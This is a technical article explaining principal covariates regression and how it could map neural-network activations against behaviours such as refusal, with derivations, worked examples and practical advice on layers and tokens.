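# Principal covariates regression for mapping the internal representations of neural networks

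## Why combine reconstruction and prediction

Principal covariates regression (PCovR) is a statistical method for summarising a large table of numbers in a few dimensions. These dimensions should be enough to reconstruct much of the table and to predict a further quantity that the table does not contain. Sijmen de Jong and Henk Kiers introduced the method in 1992 in chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement, and psychologists, economists, climate scientists and chemists have used it since. For a neural network, the table would hold numbers that the network computes internally, and the further quantity would measure something the network does.

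### Activations and targets

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. The activations of one layer for many inputs form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per number in the list. For example, 1,000 prompts and a layer 4,096 numbers wide give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix.

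A language model computes an activation for every token (a word or a piece of one), so a researcher can keep only the last token's activation, which gives one row per prompt, or keep them all. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) keeps them all. For each prompt and layer, it builds a matrix with one row per token position, subtracts the average row, and measures how strongly the tokens vary together.

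The target matrix Y contains the behaviour to be explained and has the same rows as X. To study refusal, for example, a researcher could run each of the thousand prompts twenty times and record how often the model declines to answer. Y would then be a single column of a thousand numbers, and a second behaviour would add a second column. Y can also contain labels from human raters or the model's own output scores.

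Researchers use "representation" to mean the way activations encode information about inputs, though they disagree about when the term applies. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, take the pragmatic view that a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably read that information from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. PCovR can help only with the first condition. Testing whether the network uses the information a map displays requires intervening on the network.

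### PCA and ridge regression

PCovR joins two much older methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) works on X alone. After subtracting each column's mean, it finds a small number of directions, stored as the columns of a matrix W, at right angles to one another and each of length one. Multiplying X by W gives every input a short list of coordinates, T = XW, and multiplying back by the transpose of W gives the best available reconstruction of X. PCA picks the W that minimises

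‖X − XWWᵀ‖²

where the double bars with the square mean "square every entry and add them up". The answer is the set of directions along which the rows of X vary most (the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX). For a plain example, take a table of a thousand adults with columns for height, arm length, leg length and shoe size, all scaled to the same spread. Tall people tend to have long arms and big feet, so the columns rise and fall together, and the first principal component comes out as something like overall size. One number per person then rebuilds most of the table.

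Ridge regression predicts Y from X. It finds a matrix of weights B that minimises

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error, and the term with λ penalizes large weights. Goscinski, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *scikit-matter* with 2,020 rows, each for one country in one year, and thirteen columns such as GDP, health spending and HIV prevalence. Ridge regression on those columns explained 87% of the variance in life expectancy on rows not used in the fit.

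*Some Alternatives to PLS* (Kiers, 2003) describes two problems with unpenalised regression. First, when a table has at least as many columns as rows, the regression is practically certain to reproduce the training data perfectly, by fitting peculiarities that will not recur in other data. Second, when the columns overlap in content, the regression magnifies tiny differences between them and produces enormous weights, which is called the "bouncing beta" problem. The 1,000 by 4,096 matrix above has about four times as many columns as rows, so an unpenalised regression could fit the refusal scores even if they had been shuffled at random.

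With a single target, the ridge weights define one direction in activation space, and an input's position along that direction is its predicted score. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, call a simple model like this a probe.

### What each method leaves out

The PCA loss does not depend on Y. If a behaviour depends on a direction along which the activations vary only a little, PCA will rank that direction low or spread it across many components. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify strings of binary digits in two independent ways, by an easy feature (a linear function of the digits) and by a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network classified new strings perfectly by either feature. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard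 feature for only about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clusters for the easy feature and no clear influence of the hard one. An analyst who had only that plot would probably conclude that the network had learned only the easy feature.

The original experiments are in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also applies the warning to autoencoders, networks that learn to compress activations and reconstruct them. An autoencoder's squared-error loss favours high-variance features for the same reason that PCA's does. The networks in the example are small and the tasks artificial, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

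Evidence from full-sized language models supports the same conclusion. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) predicts the brain activity of people listening to a podcast, films and stories from a language model's activations for the same words. It uses reduced-rank regression, which finds the few directions that best predict many targets together. Tens of directions were enough to reach nearly full accuracy (twenty on average for the podcast), whereas PCA generally needed hundreds. So the highest-variance directions in these models can differ from the ones most useful for a given prediction. Because the target was human brain activity, the result doesn't show how much they differ when the target is the models' own behaviour.

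Regression has the opposite defect. Suppose a refusal probe gives the same high score to a request for help with building a weapon and to a harmless chemistry question with an alarming word in it. The two prompts share a point on the probe's axis, so the axis alone can't reveal that they differ in almost everything else. Goscinski and colleagues met this problem when they used linear discriminant analysis, a method that reduces a two-way classification to a single axis, to separate oxygen atoms in molecules by electric charge. It separated them fairly well, but atoms in quite dissimilar surroundings overlapped, and the picture was hard to interpret.

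Principal component regression handles reconstruction and prediction in sequence. It runs PCA, keeps a few components, and regresses Y on those. Kiers objects that the PCA step may discard information needed to predict Y. In the network of Lampinen and colleagues, keeping only the top few components would have discarded the information about the hard feature.

### One map for both

PCovR combines reconstruction and prediction by finding linear coordinates T that minimise a weighted sum of the two errors, where the mixing parameter α is the weight on reconstruction error. Setting α to 1 gives PCA, and α near 0 gives regression. On the data used for the fit, no other set of the same number of linear coordinates has a lower weighted sum. With two coordinates, for example, the sum is no higher than it would be for a plot of a probe's score against the first principal component.

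*Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression* (Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues, 2020) includes an example with 25,600 atoms in organic crystals. Each row of X describes the surroundings of one atom, and Y is the atom's chemical shielding, the degree to which nearby electrons screen its nucleus from a magnetic field. The losses below are the share of variance in X that a two-dimensional summary fails to recover and the share in Y that it fails to predict, so lower is better.

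| Summary | Reconstruction loss | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.460 | 0.928 |
| Regression | 0.963 | 0.111 |
| PCovR, α = 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.112 |

PCA clearly separated the atoms by chemical element but was almost useless for predicting the shielding. Regression predicted well but lost nearly all of the structure, and its second dimension carried no meaningful information. *Improving Sample and Feature Selection with Principal Covariates Regression* (2020) reports the same result at α = 0, where the second component is zero when there is a single target. PCovR predicted almost as well as regression. Helfrecht and colleagues describe its reconstruction error as only marginally worse than PCA's, which seems a little generous for a rise from 0.460 to 0.585, but the trade-off is clearly a good one.

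The result is a map, usually a scatter plot with one point per input, coloured by the target. A reader should be able to see which inputs lie close together and estimate the target from a point's position. New inputs can be added to the map without refitting it. Separate regions with the same colour are perhaps the most useful thing to look for, since they suggest that different internal states can lead to the same behaviour. The two losses should appear beside the plot because they measure how much of X and Y it leaves out. Goscinski and colleagues mapped oxygen atoms in ice, with charge as the target, and the oxygens of hydroxide, hydronium and several arrangements of ordinary water appeared in separate places. A PCA map of the same atoms did not separate these very different environments.

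The gain is sometimes smaller. On the life-expectancy data, regression on two principal components explained 81% of the variance, compared with 83% for regression on two PCovR dimensions. The directions of highest variance (roughly, how rich and healthy a country is) were already closely related to life expectancy, so PCovR could add little. PCovR is more useful when the directions of highest variance are only weakly related to the target.

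### History and software

De Jong and Kiers were interested in prediction at least as much as in visualizing the data. When many predictors overlap, regression weights become unstable, and Kiers argued that shrinking the weights may not be enough to fix this. Replacing the predictors with a few good summaries should help predictions stay accurate on new data. Partial least squares, the most popular method of this type, optimizes how well the summaries represent X only indirectly, while PCovR includes this directly in its loss function.

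*Time series forecasting by principal covariate regression* (Heij, Groenen and van Dijk, 2006) used PCovR to forecast four US macroeconomic series from 132 predictors. *Forecast comparison of principal component regression and principal covariate regression* (Heij, Groenen and van Dijk, 2007) compared the two methods on simulated and real data. In the simulations, principal component regression generally did better on data that came from a few hidden factors, and PCovR did better on data that came from a regression model. On the real series, PCovR improved the forecasts in some situations. *Regularized principal covariates regression and its application to finding coupled patterns* (Fischer, 2014) applied a penalised version to climate fields.

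Psychologists had a different reason to be interested. They often want to understand how a set of questionnaire items relates to an outcome, but a regression weight reflects only what one item adds beyond all the others, not what the items share. The doctoral dissertation *Unraveling and unlocking the assets of principal covariates regression* calls PCovR "promising but overlooked" in the behavioural sciences. In its simulations, PCovR recovered the underlying components that explained the outcome better than both partial least squares and principal component regression. That work led to an R package, which Vervloet, Kiers and colleagues presented in *PCovR* (2015), using data on psychiatric symptoms as the example. Vervloet's *PCovR-package* traces the core routine to MATLAB code by de Jong and Kiers, and Vervloet, Kiers and Ceulemans released version 2.7.2 in October 2023. More recently,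 Liu, Verbeij and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Covariate Regression with Nuclear Norm Penalty*, use a new variant to predict depression from coping scores, and cognitive performance from brain images. They also warn that PCovR without a penalty tends to overfit when predictors outnumber observations, as they usually do with activations.

The revival in chemistry began in 2020, when Benjamin Helfrecht, Rose Cersonsky, Guillaume Fraux and Michele Ceriotti, then all at EPFL in Lausanne, called PCovR "underappreciated" and added a version for curved relations. Economists had used the method for forecasting, but the chemists used it to make maps, and *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (2025) defines it as a "mapping technique". Their Python library appeared in May 2021 as scikit-cosmo and took its present name, scikit-matter, in March 2023. Its *Changelog*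 lists a version of the method for categories in June 2025 and release 0.4.1 in August 2026. The library accepts any numerical table, so researchers can load activations into it.

### From molecules to neural networks

Interpretability researchers already use both reconstruction and prediction, but mostly separately. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) applied PCA, and an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck, to a language model's activations and found that they trace curving paths from layer to layer. Neither technique involved a target, so the paths may be unrelated to any particular behaviour. Probes predict a chosen behaviour but don't show how the activations differ in other ways. A PCovR map of the refusal example would place the weapon request and the chemistry question by their predicted refusal and, as far as two or three dimensions allow, by whatever else separates them inside the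 network. If they were far apart on the map, a researcher would have a reason to suspect two routes to refusal and a place to start looking for them.

This is an inference from how the method works, and there are reasons to doubt that the chemists' success will carry over to neural networks. The columns in their examples come from a fixed formula for the positions of neighbouring atoms, with the symmetries of physics built in. A network learns its columns in training, and nobody knows beforehand what they stand for. The clusters on the crystal map were easy to recognise because chemists already had names for the elements, but a cluster of prompts may have no name. Two dimensions may also be too few. Paris and Finn needed around twenty to predict brain responses to the podcast, though they were predicting a great many targets at once, and a behaviour with several independent causes could also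 need more than two. PCovR therefore still needs to be tested on activations, with the network's own behaviour as the target.

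## The objective and how to solve it

### The loss

Fitting a PCovR map means finding three matrices. The weights W turn activations into map coordinates, T = XW. The loadings P turn those coordinates back into approximate activations, and Q turns them into predictions of the target. With 1,000 prompts, 4,096 columns of activations, one refusal score and a two-dimensional map, W is 4,096 by 2, P is 2 by 4,096, and Q is just two numbers. After subtracting the mean of every column of X and Y, PCovR minimises

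α ‖X − TP‖² / ‖X‖² + (1 − α) ‖Y − TQ‖² / ‖Y‖²

The first fraction is the reconstruction loss and the second is the prediction loss. If X has 4,096 columns of activations, the target has one column, and every column has the same variance, then X has 4,096 times the target's total variance. Without the denominators, α = 0.5 would then put more than 99.9% of the weight on reconstruction.

Van Deun, Crompvoets and Ceulemans (2018), in *Obtaining insights from high-dimensional data*, give an equivalent version of the objective, which maximises α times the share of variance explained in X plus (1 − α) times the share explained in Y. They also join X and Y, suitably weighted, into one wide table Z. PCovR then amounts to predicting Z from X through a bottleneck of a few dimensions, so the activations are among their own targets.

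### Solving for the map

This loss has an exact solution, although losses with three unknown matrices often need an iterative search. The derivation below follows Helfrecht and colleagues, who stay close to de Jong and Kiers's original. To remove the denominators, we assume that X and Y each have a total sum of squares of 1.

Begin by requiring the map coordinates to be orthonormal, TᵀT = I, which means that the columns of T have length one and are at right angles. This costs nothing, because P and Q can undo any stretching or mixing of the axes. In return, the best loadings for a given T are simply P = TᵀX, and the best Q is TᵀY. The reconstruction TTᵀX is a projection of X, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖X − TTᵀX‖² = 1 − ‖TᵀX‖², and the same holds for Y. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

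α ‖TᵀX‖² + (1 − α) ‖TᵀY‖²

The next step replaces Y with its regression estimate Ŷ = XB. T must equal XW, so every map axis is a linear combination of the columns of X. Y usually has a part that no such combination can reproduce, and keeping that part could pull the solution towards coordinates that can't be computed from activations. With least-squares regression, the residual Y − Ŷ is orthogonal to every column of X, and hence to every permitted T, so removing it doesn't change the objective for any permitted map.

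With ridge regression, the equality is only approximate, and the solution is optimal for a smoothed version of the target. This is usually an advantage, because when there are more columns than rows, Ŷ would equal Y without the penalty, including its noise.

The objective now depends on a single matrix, the modified Gram matrix:

K̃ = α XXᵀ + (1 − α) ŶŶᵀ

It has one row and one column per input. The entry for two prompts is α times the dot product of their activations plus (1 − α) times the dot product of their predicted targets. Two prompts therefore count as similar if their activations differ from the average in the same way, if their predicted refusal scores do, or both. (The kernel version of PCovR puts another measure of similarity in place of the first dot product.)

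The last step is to find the eigenvectors of K̃, the vectors that K̃ stretches without turning, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. By a standard result, the best T with k columns consists of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the minimum loss is 1 minus the sum of those eigenvalues. Since all the eigenvectors come from the same matrix, adding a third dimension to a map leaves the first two unchanged if α stays the same.

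A researcher needs W to place new inputs on the map. Kiers computes it as W = X⁺T, where X⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse, which substitutes for the ordinary inverse and exists for any matrix. In *Principal covariates regression in R*, Costantini (2022) writes out the whole calculation in a few lines of code and gets the same coordinates as the R package. His code inverts XᵀX, which works for his 122 students and 20 questionnaire items but would fail if X had more columns than rows.

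Distances and angles on a PCovR plot depend partly on the software, because implementations scale the axes differently. Helfrecht and colleagues multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that the map at α = 1 is the PCA plot, while Liu and colleagues keep every axis at unit length. Van Deun and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore determines the plane of the map but not the axes within it, and the eigenvectors are just a convenient choice.

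### A worked example

Suppose that the map has one dimension and the activations contain two uncorrelated features, one with 90% of the variance and the other with 10%. Let a₁ and a₂ be the vectors of their values across the inputs, each scaled to unit length. The standardised target is y = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. The two features together predict it perfectly, with the larger feature accounting for 36% of its variance and the smaller for 64%.

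K̃ has as many rows as there are inputs, but only its effect on a₁ and a₂ matters, so a 2-by-2 matrix describes it completely. At α = 0.5 this is

```
0.5 × | 0.90  0.00 |  +  0.5 × | 0.36  0.48 |  =  | 0.63  0.24 |
      | 0.00  0.10 |           | 0.48  0.64 |     | 0.24  0.37 |
```

The eigenvalues add up to 0.63 + 0.37 = 1 and multiply to 0.63 × 0.37 − 0.24² = 0.1755, so they are 0.773 and 0.227. The eigenvector for the larger one is (0.859, 0.512), which makes the map coordinate t = 0.859a₁ + 0.512a₂. This coordinate explains 0.9 × 0.859² + 0.1 × 0.512² ≈ 0.69 of the variance in the activations and (0.6 × 0.859 + 0.8 × 0.512)² ≈ 0.86 of the variance in the target. The losses are 0.31 and 0.14, and their average before rounding is 0.227, which is 1 minus the larger eigenvalue, as it should be.

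| α | Map coordinate | Reconstruction loss | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.86a₁ + 0.51a₂ | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ | 0.61 | 0 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces prediction loss by 0.50 and raises reconstruction loss by 0.21. Lowering it further to 0 reduces prediction loss by only another 0.14 and raises reconstruction loss by another 0.30.

### The covariance version and its weak point

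The same map also comes from a matrix with one row and column per activation column. Let C = XᵀX, which is the covariance of the activations up to a constant. The requirement TᵀT = I becomes WᵀCW = I, so the matrix V = C^½W has orthonormal columns. Substituting W = C^−½V into the objective gives the modified covariance:

C̃ = α C + (1 − α) C^−½ XᵀŶŶᵀX C^−½

V holds its top eigenvectors. C̃ and K̃ have the same non-zero eigenvalues and give the same coordinates, so the choice between them depends mostly on which requires less computation. For 1,000 prompts and 4,096 columns, K̃ is 1,000 by 1,000 and C̃ is 4,096 by 4,096. The time for a full eigendecomposition grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows, so C̃ would take about seventy times as long.

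If a researcher keeps every token, the comparison reverses. With 200 tokens per prompt there are 200,000 rows, and K̃ would need about 320 gigabytes in double precision, compared with about 134 megabytes for C̃. scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.decomposition._pcovr* uses the Gram version by default when there are fewer rows than columns and the covariance version when there are more. (One sentence in its documentation gives the rule the wrong way round.)

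The weak point of the covariance version is C^−½, the inverse square root of the covariance, which divides each direction in activation space by the square root of its variance. This is harmless if all the variances are moderate. But if the activations are nearly low-rank, a few directions hold almost all of the variance, and the division greatly magnifies the rest.

The eigenvector equation shows how serious this can be. For one target and unpenalised regression, let vᵢ be the share of variance in direction i, yᵢ the target's coordinate on that direction's sample vector, and μ the largest eigenvalue. The first map coordinate then has components proportional to

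yᵢ / (μ − αvᵢ)

In the worked example these are 0.6/0.323 and 0.8/0.723, in the same ratio as 0.859 and 0.512. As vᵢ approaches zero, the component approaches yᵢ/μ rather than zero, so a direction with a billionth of the variance can still have a large influence on the map. For the map to use that direction, W has to multiply the activations along it by about 30,000, which also amplifies any rounding error from the network's arithmetic.

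Such directions can also look predictive by accident. With 1,000 inputs, a direction unrelated to the target will explain about a thousandth of the target's variance by chance, so 500 of them together would explain about half.

Software can limit the damage, but the defaults give little protection. scikit-matter's *Source code for skmatter.utils._pcovr_utils* drops eigenvalues of C below 10⁻¹² and inverts the rest. The threshold is absolute, so multiplying X by 1,000 multiplies every eigenvalue by a million and can bring back directions that the code had dropped. For 200,000 rows and 4,096 columns of unit variance, the eigenvalues add up to about 800 million. If the largest is a tenth of that total, rounding can produce errors of about 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times the threshold, so the code can invert a number that is mostly rounding error.

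Ridge regression addresses the statistical side of the problem, because it multiplies each yᵢ by a factor that approaches zero as the variance does. But the default penalty in scikit-matter is only 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns of unit variance, a direction with a billionth of the total variance would keep more than 99.9% of its influence. The Gram version avoids the inverse square root but has the same weakness inside Ŷ. For activations, it seems safer to use a much larger penalty or discard the smallest directions before fitting.

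### The two ends of the scale

At α = 1, the target term drops out of K̃, leaving XXᵀ, so the map is the PCA map. Regressing Y on the map's coordinates gives principal component regression.

At α = 0, Van Deun and colleagues call the result ordinary regression, while Liu and colleagues call it reduced-rank regression. Kiers gives the condition that determines which description applies. K̃ equals ŶŶᵀ, and its number of non-zero eigenvalues is the number of linearly independent columns in Ŷ. If the map has at least that many dimensions, it holds all of Ŷ and recovers the full regression. If it has fewer, it holds the best summary of Ŷ in that number of dimensions, which is reduced-rank regression, the method Paris and Finn used to predict brain activity. A single refusal score therefore needs only one dimension. Predicting five unrelated behaviours from a two-dimensional map would be less accurate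 than using five separate probes, even at α = 0.

Helfrecht and colleagues show how much this can matter. They mapped 10,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset with twelve properties as targets, using hand-made descriptors of atomic structure as X. On the half of the molecules that they kept out of the fit, the losses of linear PCovR were:

| Dimensions | Loss | α = 0 | Best α | α = 1 |
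|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prediction | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | Reconstruction | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 12 | Prediction | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 12 | Reconstruction | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The "best α" (0.45 for two dimensions and 0.4 for twelve) is the value that minimizes the unweighted sum of the two losses. In two dimensions, even α = 0 left a third of the variance in the properties unexplained. The number of columns in Y can overstate the number of independent targets. Four of the twelve properties were internal energy at two temperatures, enthalpy and free energy, and in the kernel version their prediction errors fell together as the map gained dimensions. Two measures of refusal would probably behave the same way.

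When a map has spare dimensions, the loss at exactly α = 0 doesn't determine all of its axes. With one target, the second eigenvalue is zero and the second axis is undetermined, which is why that axis was meaningless for regression on the crystal data. At any α above zero, reconstruction determines it. In the worked example, adding a second dimension would leave the reconstruction loss at 0.61 for α = 0 but reduce it to zero for every larger α, because two dimensions are enough for two features. Helfrecht and colleagues saw a similar sudden drop in their twelve-dimensional map and inferred that some of the properties were highly correlated. A map with spare dimensions should therefore use a small positive α.

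### Refitting the target and the ridge penalty

PCovR uses the ridge regression predictions Ŷ only to help choose the axes. To predict, scikit-matter then regresses the original target Y on the map coordinates. Helfrecht and colleagues allow for a penalty in this second regression, but scikit-matter doesn't apply one. The second regression undoes part of the shrinkage from the ridge regression.

In the worked example, ridge regression with a penalty of λ = 0.1 multiplies the target's two coordinates by 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. It therefore predicts 0.54a₁ + 0.40a₂, with a prediction loss of 0.16. At α = 0 the map axis points in the direction of this prediction. Refitting y to that axis multiplies the prediction by 1.43, giving 0.77a₁ + 0.57a₂, and reduces the loss to 0.08. The overall size of the prediction is now about right, but its proportions are unchanged and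 still favour the high-variance feature.

Björkström and Sundberg (2007), in *A two-parametric class of predictors in multivariate regression*, call this rescaled version least-squares ridge regression. So for a single target, PCovR at α = 0 has the same direction as a ridge probe but makes larger predictions. The two should have equal correlations with the target but different squared errors.

The refit undoes more of the shrinkage as the map gains dimensions. Once the map has as many dimensions as X has independent columns, the coordinates contain everything in X and the refit is an unpenalised regression. scikit-matter keeps every component by default, so a user who forgets to set the number could lose the penalty's protection against overfitting. With two or three dimensions, the refit estimates only two or three coefficients per target, so it adds little overfitting. Most of the remaining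 risk comes from the choice of axes, where the penalty still applies.

### The two directions of an axis

In PCA, the matrix that reconstructs the activations is the transpose of the one that projects them onto the map, so each axis has a single direction in activation space. In PCovR this generally holds only at α = 1. For orthonormal coordinates, the loadings are

P = TᵀX = WᵀC

so they equal the weights multiplied by the covariance of the activations. Costantini checked the special case numerically and found that the weights and loadings were proportional at α = 1.

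The weights give the direction along which to read an activation's position on the axis, and the loadings give the direction in which activations typically move as that position changes. In the worked example at α = 0.5, the weights on the two features are 0.91 and 1.62, and the loadings are 0.82 and 0.16. The second feature has the larger weight because its values are small and have to be magnified. It has the smaller loading because it varies little across the map. If the two features have perpendicular directions in activation space, the weights point 61 degrees away from the first feature's direction and the loadings only 11 degrees. "The direction of the axis" could therefore mean either of two directions about 50 degrees apart.

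Neuroscientists ran into this problem when interpreting the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed first multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data, as the formula for P does. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this method to support vector machines, a common type of classifier, because correlations among the inputs can distort the raw weights. For example, a connection between brain regions can have a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in another connection.

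Researchers have since applied this distinction to neural networks, calling the reading direction a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) examines concept activation vectors, which are directions in activation space that represent a concept such as "striped". It finds that a linear classifier's filter can accurately predict whether a concept is present and still point in the wrong direction. Patterns gave better estimates of a model's sensitivity to a concept and were better for correcting shortcuts the model had learned from flaws in its data.

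*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on Waterbirds, a set of bird images whose backgrounds are a misleading clue to the type of bird. The paper models an activation as the sum of an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise. Moving gradually from the filter to the pattern steadily improved its results. For the pattern, it uses the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

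With a yes-or-no target and unpenalised regression, PCovR at α = 0 gives both the linear-probe direction and the difference-of-means direction. Its weights are proportional to those of the probe, and its loadings are proportional to XᵀY, which points along the difference of means. As α rises, the weights and loadings both turn towards the principal components, and at α = 1 they point in the same direction.

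This matters for steering, which adds a vector to a network's activations to change its output. Since PW = I, adding the loadings of one axis to an activation moves its point one unit along that axis and leaves its other map coordinates unchanged. Adding the weights of that axis will generally change the other coordinates too. The loadings therefore look like the better choice for steering, and the weights look like the right choice for monitoring. This is an inference from the algebra and from the two studies of patterns, neither of which used PCovR. Only an experiment can show whether the network's behaviour changes as the map predicts.

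### Related methods

Principal component regression chooses its axes without using the target, and this weakness also appears in physics. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) uses the arrangement of neighbouring particles in a glass to predict how readily each particle moves. It compares each component's variance with its correlation to the target and concludes that choosing components by variance alone can make the regression less accurate. PCovR with any α below 1 also takes into account how well the axes predict the target.

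Partial least squares is closer to PCovR. For a single target y, it finds the unit-length weight vector w that maximises the squared covariance between Xw and y, which is proportional to the variance of Xw times its squared correlation with y. It then subtracts what that axis explains and repeats, whereas PCovR solves for all its axes together.

Kiers notes two differences between the objectives. Partial least squares multiplies its two quantities and PCovR adds them, so in PCovR a very good reconstruction can make up for a poor prediction. Partial least squares also uses the variance of Xw, whereas PCovR uses the amount of variance that Xw explains in X. These can differ because a summary can vary a lot and still reconstruct the other columns badly. Kiers also proposed power regression, which multiplies the two explained shares. Rescaling X or Y doesn't change its answer, but it needs an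 iterative algorithm.

*The PLS Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistical software, compares three of these methods on eleven made-up observations with two predictors and one response. Like the example above, this one has two uncorrelated components and one target, so the manual's figures are enough to calculate PCovR's result.

| One-dimensional summary | Variance explained in X | Variance explained in Y |
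|---|---|---|
| Principal component regression | 93% | 9% |
| Partial least squares | 89% | 27% |
| PCovR, α = 0.5 (calculated) | 53% | 76% |
| Reduced-rank regression | 15% | 100% |

Costantini writes that PCovR at α = 0.5 resembles partial least squares, but in the two-feature example partial least squares has the same losses as PCovR at α ≈ 0.81 (0.12 for reconstruction and 0.49 for prediction). With only two features, some α always matches, because every compromise lies on the arc between the first component and the target. With more features there may be no match, and Van Deun and colleagues state that, in general, no value of α turns PCovR into partial least squares.

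The difference is clearest for directions with very little variance. In partial least squares, the components of the first coordinate are proportional to vᵢyᵢ, so they vanish as vᵢ approaches zero, whereas in PCovR they tend to yᵢ/μ. Partial least squares therefore gives almost no weight to the tiny directions that cause problems when activations are nearly low-rank, while PCovR has to rely on the ridge penalty to suppress them. For the same reason, partial least squares would be slow to detect a behaviour that depends on a low-variance direction, such as the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

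Continuum regression, which Mervyn Stone and Rodney Brooks introduced in 1990, connects several of these methods with one parameter, here called γ. For a single target it chooses a weight vector of length one that maximises

(squared correlation of Xw with y) × (variance of Xw)^(γ/(1 − γ))

As Björkström and Sundberg explain, continuum regression gives ordinary regression at γ = 0, partial least squares at γ = ½, and principal component regression in the limit γ = 1. For a single target, continuum regression and PCovR therefore have the same endpoints but generally give different solutions between them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses continuum regression to move between filter and pattern. This works because the first weight vector in partial least squares is proportional to Xᵀy, which for a yes-or-no target is the difference of means.

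Predictive accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one method over another. Björkström and Sundberg compared six methods on simulated data with several targets. The six included ridge regression and three forms of partial least squares, but not PCovR. On most types of data all six did about equally well, though ridge regression and its rescaled version had larger errors in some cases, apparently because one factor per target was too few. The argument for PCovR is that no linear map with the same number of dimensions and the same prediction loss on the fitted data reconstructs the activations better.

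## Preparing the data and choosing the settings

Before fitting a map, a researcher must choose which activations go into X, what Y measures, how to scale both, what value to give α and how many dimensions to keep. The published advice on α and the number of dimensions comes mostly from chemistry and psychology. The evidence about activations comes from work on probes, steering and autoencoders, so applying it to PCovR is an inference.

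### Which layer

The best layer is often not the last one, although the last is a common default because it is closest to the output. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes on every layer of 25 language models. Across 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset and settings, the best layer beat the last one by three percentage points on average. The best layer's position depended on the task and on how they turned many tokens into one row. It came early in the network in 61% of runs when they averaged over tokens, and late in 67% when they used the summary token that encoders place at the start of a text.

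These models had at most 581 million parameters, and the decoder-only ones, the type behind today's chatbots, were tested only on multiple-choice questions. The percentages may therefore not apply to large chatbots, but the advice to try several layers probably does.

Batra and colleagues also propose an index that picks a layer without labels, based on the shape of the activations and a mild preference for late-middle layers. It recovered about 40% of the possible gain. PCovR users need this index less because they always have a target to predict. They can fit a ridge regression to the same refusal scores at each layer and compare the prediction losses on held-out prompts.

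Reconstruction loss is a poor guide for choosing a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in Pythia-1.4B one direction accounts for 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. A one-dimensional PCA map would have a reconstruction loss of about 0.06 at layer 12 and 0.89 at the last layer. The difference comes from a few huge activation values and doesn't mean layer 12 is simpler in any useful sense.

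The best layer can also depend on whether the map is for predicting behaviour or planning interventions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge probes to Gemma-3-27B and chose the layer and token position on held-out data. Their probe generalised best at layer 32, but adding its direction to the activations changed the model's choices most at layer 23.

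Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a model's activations as a list with one entry per layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that, for Qwen2 and Llama models, the last entry, unlike the earlier ones, has already passed through the network's final normalisation, which brings activations to a similar overall size. Anyone comparing layers should therefore either normalise them all or leave the last one out.

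### Which tokens

In a decoder-only model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), linear probes at layer 23 predicted task labels with 82–90% accuracy using the last token and 47–57% using the thirtieth token from the end. Gilg and colleagues read the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn, which comes after the whole request and before any of the answer. This seems a natural choice for the refusal example too.

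The last token doesn't always work best. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results by averaging over all tokens. Its explanation is that evidence of a text's language is spread throughout the text, while the last token may be a punctuation mark. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance themes in sentences. The last token worked best for the environmental task, while max pooling, which takes the largest value in each column across all the tokens, worked best for the other two.

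Averaging suits a linear map particularly well because a prompt's point on the map is then the average of its tokens' points. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same property in probes, scoring every token and then averaging the scores. The token scores also provide a heat map of the text. A researcher could likewise plot the tokens of one prompt on a finished map to see which lie towards the refusal side. Averaging discards how the tokens vary around the mean, though adding higher cumulants preserves some of this variation.

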